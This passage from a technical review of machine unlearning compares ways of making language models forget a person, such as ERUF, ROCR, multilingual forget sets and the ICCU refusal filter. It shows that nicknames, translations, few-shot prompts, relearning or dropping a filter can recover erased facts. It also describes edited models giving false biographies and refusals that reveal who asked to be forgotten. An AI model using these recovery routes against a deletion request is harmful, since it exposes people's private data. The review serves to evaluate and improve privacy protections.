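where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the $k$ strengths. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its original component. The update therefore depends more on details specific to the forget set, and later training on similar material is less likely to reverse it.

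A prompt with suitable examples can bring back some suppressed knowledge without any retraining. When Sondej and colleagues put five answered questions on the same subject before each test question, NPO's score on the biology questions rose from 0.139 to 0.511, close to the original model's 0.517. RepSelect's score stayed at 0.001.

### Distillation into a fresh model

Another response is to discard the old weights through distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden knowledge passes from teacher to student.

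Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a reference model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the reference model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the reference model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference model. An experiment with arithmetic showed the same pattern.

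The behavioural definition of unlearning is limited because a model can match the reference model on every prompt the tester tries and still hold knowledge that the reference model never had. Testing more names wouldn't reveal that knowledge if the two models also agree under those names.

Developers usually have no reference model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned the forgotten skills much more slowly than their teachers, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. Their resistance depended on how well the teacher had unlearned. In arithmetic, a model unlearned with RMU still solved 6.8% of the problems it should have forgotten, compared with 1.3% for another method, and its student was less resistant to relearning.

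Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper version, called UNDO, starts from a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N.$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ controls how much of the old model to discard. With $\alpha=0$ the weights don't change, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ the student starts from random weights. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but required more training to repair the student. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and used 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining required.

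The benefit was smaller in a more realistic test. On WMDP with Gemma-2 2B, UNDO slowed relearning but lowered general-knowledge accuracy by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered similar trade-offs. Lee and colleagues suspect that their student models had too little training, since they were trained on only 0.015% as much text as the original model.

The alias problem could remain after distillation, because a student learns whatever its teacher still reveals in the training text. If the teacher no longer answers questions about "Teodora Vashkirin" but still predicts "ferry" in sentences about "Wren", the student could learn that prediction too. A developer would still need to check aliases before distilling the model.

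### What relearning implies for aliases

The relearning results make it more plausible that a forgotten fact will survive under another name, because a name can only retrieve a fact that remains in the model. They don't show that a nickname alone would retrieve it. Unlearning may have blocked only the path from the full name, or it may have disrupted something that every name depends on, and a relearning test under the full name could give the same result in both cases. A nickname such as "Wren" would work without retraining only in the first case.

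Results from Sondej and colleagues suggest that the wording of a fact affects how far training on it spreads. In the small model Llama-3.2 1B, they compared the gradient for unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" with gradients for other sentences. The overlap was as high as 84% for facts about other capitals, about 50% for German and Spanish translations, and weak for Russian and Portuguese ones. One training step could therefore affect a different fact in similar wording more than the same fact in another language. They made this comparison for only one fact, and none of the translations replaced a name with a nickname.

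Relearning requires the ability to train the model, through either public weights or a company's fine-tuning service, whereas anyone who can type a question can try an alias. A model that resists aliases but not relearning could therefore be safe enough to offer through a chat window but unsafe to release for download.

None of these studies tested nicknames before and after retraining. With invented people, a tester could ask the unlearned model and the reference model about Teodora as "Wren", give both the same additional training, then ask again. If only the unlearned model began to answer correctly after retraining, the nickname would be retrieving knowledge that unlearning had hidden. The tester would need the first answers to check whether the nickname had already worked before retraining.

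### Leaks of details nobody asked for

An unlearned model can also withhold the requested fact but reveal a different one. Gu, Qu and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that write computer code, in *Mitigating Sensitive Information Leakage in LLMs4Code through Machine Unlearning*. They used 500 invented résumés containing details such as addresses, passwords and bank balances, and turned questions about them into code for the model to complete. A direct leak reveals the requested detail, and an indirect leak reveals another private detail, such as a phone number when the request was for a password.

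In CodeLlama-34B, unlearning reduced the direct share of leaks from 0.53 to 0.38 and raised the indirect share from 0.47 to 0.62. Gu and colleagues conclude that unlearned models become more likely to leak private details indirectly. But these figures are shares of the leaks that remained, and the total had fallen a great deal. Multiplying the shares by the total leak rate gives the percentage of answers with each kind of leak:

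| CodeLlama-34B | Any leak | Direct leak | Indirect leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.7 | 17.3 | 15.4 |
| After unlearning | 6.1 | 2.3 | 3.8 |

Unlearning cut direct leaks by about 87% and indirect leaks by about 75%, so indirect leaks made up a larger share of those that remained. Only about 30 answers to the 500 prompts still leaked anything, too few to measure that share precisely. But the indirect share also rose in the other seven models and with all three unlearning methods, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

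The study doesn't report training the models on these résumés before unlearning. Without that step, a model couldn't have learned an invented person's password, so some of the apparent leaks might be guesses or details repeated from the prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how models respond to such prompts than of what they retain from training.

Indirect leaks still matter for a test of aliases. A tester who asks for Teodora's address and searches the answer only for that address would miss a sentence that gives her profession and birthplace. Unlearned models can also write a name they were meant to forget in their reasoning, as Qwen3 8B did with Elon Musk's.

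### Revealing who was forgotten

The way a model withholds information can reveal what it has unlearned. In the answers that Gu and colleagues classified after unlearning, models replaced private details with symbols such as asterisks in 11.5% of cases and said that the information was unknown or unavailable in 7.6%. If a model responds like this about one person but answers normally about similar people, the difference suggests that it has unlearned that person.

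Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, found that a model's refusals can reveal who it was made to forget. This can harm a private person even if the model repeats none of the forgotten facts, because she may not want others to know that she asked for deletion. A reference model would have no reason to treat Teodora differently from any other stranger, so a model that refuses only when asked about her doesn't match the reference model's behavior.

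## Methods that aim at the entity and not its name

Most unlearning methods train the model on examples that call the target by one name, so any forgetting that extends to a nickname or a translation is a side effect. Some methods are designed to cover other references too. They weaken the model's internal representation of a person, redirect that representation to someone else, train on a broader forget set, or leave the model unchanged and block questions about the target.

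### Weakening a person's signature

ERUF, the method of Mahmood and colleagues, assumes that questions about a person push the model's internal vectors in a characteristic direction. To find it, they wrote 5,824 prompts from 604 facts about their eleven targets. The prompts range from plain requests for a fact to false claims that the model has to check. They recorded the activity in the model's MLPs and computed

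$$d=\text{mean}(S_{\text{pos}})-\text{mean}(S_{\text{neg}}),$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ holds the standardised activations for prompts about the target, and $S_{\text{neg}}$ those for other prompts, most of them about the other ten targets. Comparing one singer with other singers should cancel out whatever singers have in common.

In Llama-3.1 8B, this direction separated the targets best in the middle and late layers, so ERUF intervenes there. Those layers are a sensible place to catch aliases because Sakata and colleagues found that the representations of different names for one entity converge in the early layers.

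The intervention splits the hidden state $h$ into a part along the unit vector $v$ in that direction and a part at right angles to it:

$$h=h_\parallel+h_\perp,\qquad h_\parallel=(v^\top h)\,v.$$

ERUF keeps $h_\perp$ and shrinks $h_\parallel$. In effect, the new state is

$$h'=h_\perp+(1-g)\,h_\parallel,\qquad g=\sigma\big(k(z-\tau)\big),$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the state's projection onto $v$ exceeds its average. The gate $g$ limits the change to states that point strongly towards the target. With the paper's settings, $\tau=3$ and $k=1.6$, it removes 4% of $h_\parallel$ at $z=1$, half at $z=3$ and 96% at $z=5$. A question about clock repair in general should therefore pass almost unchanged, while a question about Teodora Vashkirin should lose most of her signature.

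This gate works only while it is attached to the running model. To make the effect last, ERUF trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to behave the same way. Each time the gate opens, ERUF stores the prompt, the suppressed answer and the original model's factual answer. The adapter's training loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{fact}}+\lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}+\lambda_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}}.$$

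The first teaches the adapter to prefer the suppressed answer to the factual one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fact}}$ makes the factual answer less probable. The last two limit changes on ordinary prompts. The name term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{name}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t\log\Big(1-\sum_{w\in V_{\text{name}}}p_\theta(w\,|\,x,y_{<t})\Big),$$

which grows as the model gives more probability to the tokens of the person's name, $V_{\text{name}}$. So part of ERUF aims at the name after all.

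Mahmood and colleagues removed two of these terms in turn. EL10 is the probability of words associated with the target after unlearning, divided by their probability before it.

| Training loss | Answers that name the target, % | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0 | 0.07 |
| Without the name term | 3.3 | 1.28 |
| Without the fact term | 0 | 1.10 |

Without either term, the model still rarely named the target, but the associated words became slightly more probable than before unlearning. By the paper's criteria, this result is obfuscation rather than attenuation. Obfuscation is close to what other researchers call suppression.

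The ablation is less decisive than it looks. The word list for EL10 can include pieces of the person's name, and the name term penalises exactly those tokens, so part of the drop in EL10 follows directly from the training objective. The result also depends on the gate. With $\tau=2.5$ and $k=2.5$, EL10 was 4.3 in one run and 14.9 in another, even with every loss term included.

### Where ERUF fails, and what it costs

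ERUF did not work on every model. The table gives averages, over three training runs where available.

| Model | Answers that name the target, % | EL10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Llama 8B | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 3B | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.4 | 1.46 |
| Llama 3B | 0 | 3.06 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 0 | 6.19 |
| Qwen 8B | 3.3 | 11.03 |
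| DeepSeek 3B | 45.6 | 15.39 |

Mahmood and colleagues suggest that reasoning models (Qwen and DeepSeek here) need to be a certain size before ERUF works. That fits the Qwen results, but size can't be the whole explanation, since ERUF worked on Mistral 3B and failed on Llama 3B. In four of the five failures, the model had almost stopped naming the target, so a tester who searched only for the name would have counted them as successes. The encouraging results for aliases all come from Llama-3.1 8B, and nobody has shown that they hold on the models where EL10 rose.

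ERUF also made the model forget people who were not targets. Mahmood and colleagues give no figures for its effect on other musicians, but one of their experiments allows an estimate of the wider damage. After they unlearned five people, including Ariana Grande and Barack Obama, the rate at which the model named five others, who were not yet targets, fell from 80% to 57%. It fell most for Angelina Jolie, from 83% to 33%, and not at all for Taylor Swift, so the damage wasn't confined to musicians. The percentages are consistent with only six answers per person. Elsewhere the paper describes the rate for these five at that stage as near zero, which would mean much worse damage.

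General ability held up better. Scores on six of eight standard benchmarks changed by about half a point or less, while BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 4.5 points and SocialIQA, a test of social reasoning, by 3.9. On TOFU, which doesn't test aliases, a single run reached a forget quality of 0.99, where 1 means no detectable difference from the reference model, and the utility score matched the original model's. The whole procedure took about 15 hours on one GPU for Llama-3.1 8B and about 25 for Qwen 32B.

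### Redirecting the concept

Ye and colleagues' method, ROCR (rank-one concept redirection), edits a few early layers so that the model treats one person as another. In their main example, the edited model treats Stephen King as Donald Trump.

Like the editing method MEMIT, ROCR changes an MLP's weight matrix $W$ so that a key retrieves a new value. It works on one layer at a time:

1. Run five sentences that contain "Stephen King", and average the key $k_f$ and the hidden state $h_f$ at the last token of the name.
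2. Run sentences that contain "Donald Trump", and average the hidden state $h_t$ in the same way.
3. Change $W$ so that King's key produces the old value plus $h_t-h_f$, which moves the hidden state from King to Trump.

With $R=h_t-h_f$, the change to the weights is

$$\Delta=R\,k_f^\top P\,(k_fk_f^\top P+I)^{-1}.$$

The matrix $P$ protects other knowledge by restricting the edit to directions that the keys from 100,000 Wikipedia entries don't use. Ye and colleagues compute $P$ from these entries once per model.

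As with MEMIT, the effect on an alias depends on how similar its key $k'$ is to the canonical name's:

$$\Delta k'=R\,\frac{k_f^\top P\,k'}{1+k_f^\top P\,k_f}.$$

Suppose $k_f^\top P\,k_f$ is 9 for "Teodora Vashkirin", and $k_f^\top P\,k'$ is 1 for "Wren". The edit would then move the full name nine tenths of the way to the replacement and the nickname only one tenth. ROCR is meant to edit a concept, but it locates that concept through the name. A description such as "the clockmaker who rebuilt the tide clock at Port Sellick" ends in a different name, so the edit would probably not affect it.

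Conversely, the edit would affect a namesake, because the key forms at the last token of the name, before the model has processed the rest of the question. In "Teodora Vashkirin released which album first?", nothing up to that token shows that the question is about the singer, so the edit would redirect answers about her as well as about the clockmaker.

Ye and colleagues report no systematic test of aliases or namesakes. Their examples include "Stephen Edwin King" and "King", and the answers to both drew on Trump, but both forms end in the same word as the canonical name.

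The main evidence for ROCR comes from ORT, a benchmark of four question formats by the same researchers. The table shows how much ROCR reduced the probability of the right answer, in percent. Figures in brackets are for facts the model should have kept.

| Format | Llama3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 71.5 (3.5) | 59.0 (7.2) |
| Fill in the blank | 59.6 (7.8) | 44.9 (6.4) |
| Multiple choice | 24.5 (3.1) | 18.7 (1.9) |
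| Letter by letter | 28.7 (1.8) | 22.2 (rose by 3.3) |

On Llama, ROCR beat all four older methods in every format, with little loss of other knowledge. On Mistral, NPO removed more than ROCR in the fill-in-the-blank format, but it also reduced the model's performance on retained facts by almost a third. One ROCR edit took 21 seconds, not counting the one-off Wikipedia calculation, while the other methods took between 2 and 40 minutes.

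However, the method falls short of the form-independent unlearning that Ye and colleagues call for. After the edit, Llama still assigned a 54% probability to the correct letter in multiple-choice questions, down from 71%. Guessing would give 25%, so the edit achieved 38% of the possible reduction, compared with about 31% for gradient ascent.

### False answers about a real person

A model edited in this way gives false details about Stephen King instead of indicating that it lacks information about him. In its answers, he is a businessman and the 45th president, his first novel is *The Art of the Deal*, and his family settled in Queens. When Ye and colleagues redirected King to the video game Minecraft, the model's answers placed his family in Sweden.

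Ye and colleagues count these fluent replies as a strength because they reveal nothing about the real King. But they could be worse than the original answers for someone who has asked for erasure. Most readers would notice that King was never president, but few could tell that a model had given Teodora Vashkirin another clockmaker's criminal record. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so a company that used ROCR to meet her request might give her grounds for a new complaint.

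Redirecting to an obscure person would not solve this, and in tests by Ye and colleagues, less famous replacements generally produced less forgetting.

Two variants of ROCR avoid substituting another person's biography. One redirects the name to random noise, which produced slightly less forgetting than standard ROCR. The other redirects it to a vector that triggers a refusal. This variant did best on direct questions, but its results varied more between formats, much like those of ordinary refusal training. It seems the better choice for a real person, although a refusal can reveal that the person asked the company to forget them.

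### Broader forget sets

When unlearning misses a reference to an entity, the simplest response is to add that reference to the forget set. Skow and colleagues tested this across languages with the nine models that had learned TOFU's facts in six languages. The table adds results for three-language forget sets to those for English alone and for all six languages, as percentages of answers.

| Languages in the forget set | Full leakage | Gibberish |
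|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3 | 3.1 |
| Best three | 19.6 | 12.9 |
| All six | 13.7 | 16.9 |

Using three languages achieved most of the reduction in leakage that six did, but it also produced most of the gibberish, so leakage may have fallen partly because some answers were unreadable. Damage to retained facts was slightly lower with the best three languages than with English alone.

Skow and colleagues identified the "best three" languages by training on all 20 possible combinations, which a developer can't do for each request. The choice matters, because in the set that included Hausa, Nepali and Swahili, the worst three languages left about twice as much access as the best three.

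Their method COVER predicts a good combination without any forget data. It starts from harmless questions that exist in every language. For question $i$ in a source language $s$, it compares the model's internal vector with the vectors for questions in another language $t$:

$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\neq i}a_{s,t}(i,j),$$

where $a_{s,t}(i,j)$ is the cosine similarity between question $i$ in $s$ and question $j$ in $t$. The margin is large if the model represents a question much like its own translation and unlike any other question. Averaging over questions gives $M_{s\to t}$, which serves as a forecast of how well forgetting in $s$ will carry over to $t$.

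Each language outside a proposed set $S$ then takes the margin of its closest member,

$$c_t(S)=\max_{s\in S}M_{s\to t},$$

and the simplest version of the method picks the set with the highest average $c_t$. This favours languages that complement each other over three that all cover the same neighbours. The full version also considers the worst-covered language and how uneven the coverage is. It learned how to weigh these features from 180 earlier results, each an average of five training runs, so its low cost per request comes after a large initial outlay.

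On new forget requests in the lower-resource set, COVER's choices left 27% to 45% of the learned access in the languages without forget examples, compared with 37% to 50% for an average combination of languages. For Aya and Qwen, the full version of COVER chose the same languages as the simple one. For Llama, reusing the best combination from an earlier request worked at least as well, and clearly better on one request.

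The gain in written answers was smaller. Full leakage was about 25% to 26% with COVER, compared with 27% to 29% with three comparison sets. On real news articles with human translations, COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% for Aya and 2.6% for Qwen when prompts began at the start of the article, and by 2% or less when they began in the middle.

Skow and colleagues varied languages, not names. A developer could also add questions about "Wren" to the forget set, but only after learning that people call Teodora by that name. Adding guessed names could damage other knowledge, as happened when Kim and colleagues added facts the model had never learned.

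### Filters around an unchanged model

A company can also block certain questions or answers without changing the weights. The crudest filter looks for an exact string. In December 2024, ChatGPT users found that it broke off with an error instead of writing the name "David Mayer", and a few other names had the same effect. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged this name by mistake. Such a block affects everyone with the name, and a filter that matches only the full name would miss a nickname or a misspelling.

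*ICCU* describes a filter that compares meanings. It groups the forget questions into clusters, stores the centre of each cluster as a vector, and has a language model write a short rule that describes the cluster. It can then delete the questions themselves. When a user asks something, the filter works in two stages:

1. It turns the question into a vector and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. If the distance is above a threshold, the model answers normally.
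2. Otherwise, a language model reads the rules for the three nearest clusters and decides whether the question matches one. If it does, the system refuses.

The second stage makes the filter more selective, reducing refusals on MMLU's general-knowledge questions from 5.0% with the distance check alone to 3.1%. The filter refused 27.4% when it skipped the distance check and checked every question against the rules.

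The comparison method is a classifier that learned to separate forget questions from retain questions in English. The table gives the percentage of questions about TOFU authors that each system refused. Each system was supposed to forget 20 of the 200 authors.

| Form of the question | Classifier, forget | Classifier, retain | ICCU, forget | ICCU, retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 92.5 | 0.6 |
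| Paraphrased | 92.0 | 0.2 | 94.0 | 1.4 |
| Spanish | 71.7 | 1.0 | 94.0 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.2 | 0.1 | 93.8 | 1.8 |
| Italian | 17.0 | 0 | 93.7 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 11.5 | 0 | 92.5 | 1.0 |
| Russian | 11.3 | 0.2 | 94.5 | 4.9 |
| Chinese | 6.7 | 0.6 | 90.7 | 27.7 |

The classifier handled paraphrases well but missed most questions in Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Chinese. ICCU refused at least 90% in every language. The paper's explanation is that ICCU's embedding model represents different languages in one space. ICCU was weakest in Chinese, where it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

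The results on the original questions are weak evidence, because ICCU seems to have built its clusters from the test questions themselves, and its threshold is designed to let at least 95% of them through to the second stage. The translated questions are a fairer test. Machine translation into Russian usually rewrites a name in Cyrillic, so the Russian result suggests that the filter also handles transliteration. The filter can't have relied on the topic alone, since ICCU answered about 95% of the retain questions, which ask about the same kinds of facts for other authors.

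Nicknames are harder, because a rule written from questions that use Teodora Vashkirin's full name wouldn't include "Wren". The model behind the filter might know the nickname from its training and answer a question the filter missed. ICCU's published tests don't cover this case. Language models can also fail to apply a list of names they are given. In another comparison in the paper, Llama-3 8B was given the full names of all the authors to forget and recognised only 51% of the questions about them. Llama-2 7B, given the same names, recognised 18%.

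This kind of filter is easy to extend. After 20 successive requests covering 100 authors, the refusal rate for each earlier request had moved by no more than two percentage points. Removing a rule reverses the corresponding request. But the stored rules create a privacy problem, because a rule precise enough to recognise questions about Teodora has to describe her.

### How the approaches compare

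| Approach | Other ways of referring to the target | Harm to other knowledge | The original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERUF | Much less recovery under aliases in one model; weaker for descriptions | Less mention of people who were not targets | Signal weakened by an adapter |
| ROCR | No systematic alias test; uneven across question formats | Small losses; false claims about the target; probably affects namesakes | Probably intact, but harder to reach by name |
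| Several languages, chosen by COVER | Less leakage in other languages; nicknames untested | More gibberish than with English alone | Weights changed; removal not shown |
| ICCU | Holds for paraphrases and six languages; nicknames untested | About 3% of general questions refused; far more in Chinese | Untouched |

Only ERUF has direct evidence on nicknames, and it is also the approach with the clearest sign of harm to other people.

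The last column matters most when outsiders can obtain the model. ICCU doesn't protect against them, because anyone who runs the weights without the filter has the original model. ERUF adds an adapter to the original weights, so if a developer released the two separately, users could switch the unlearning off. Merging them prevents that, but relearning might still recover the facts, and neither Mahmood and colleagues nor Ye and colleagues report a relearning test. Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one could make recovery harder, but it would take much more compute than any of these methods.

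When people can reach a model only through a company's website, the choice of method depends more on the errors each method makes. A refusal to answer a harmless question in Chinese is a nuisance, but the user can see it. A false biography produced by ROCR is harder to notice, and the person it describes may never learn of it.
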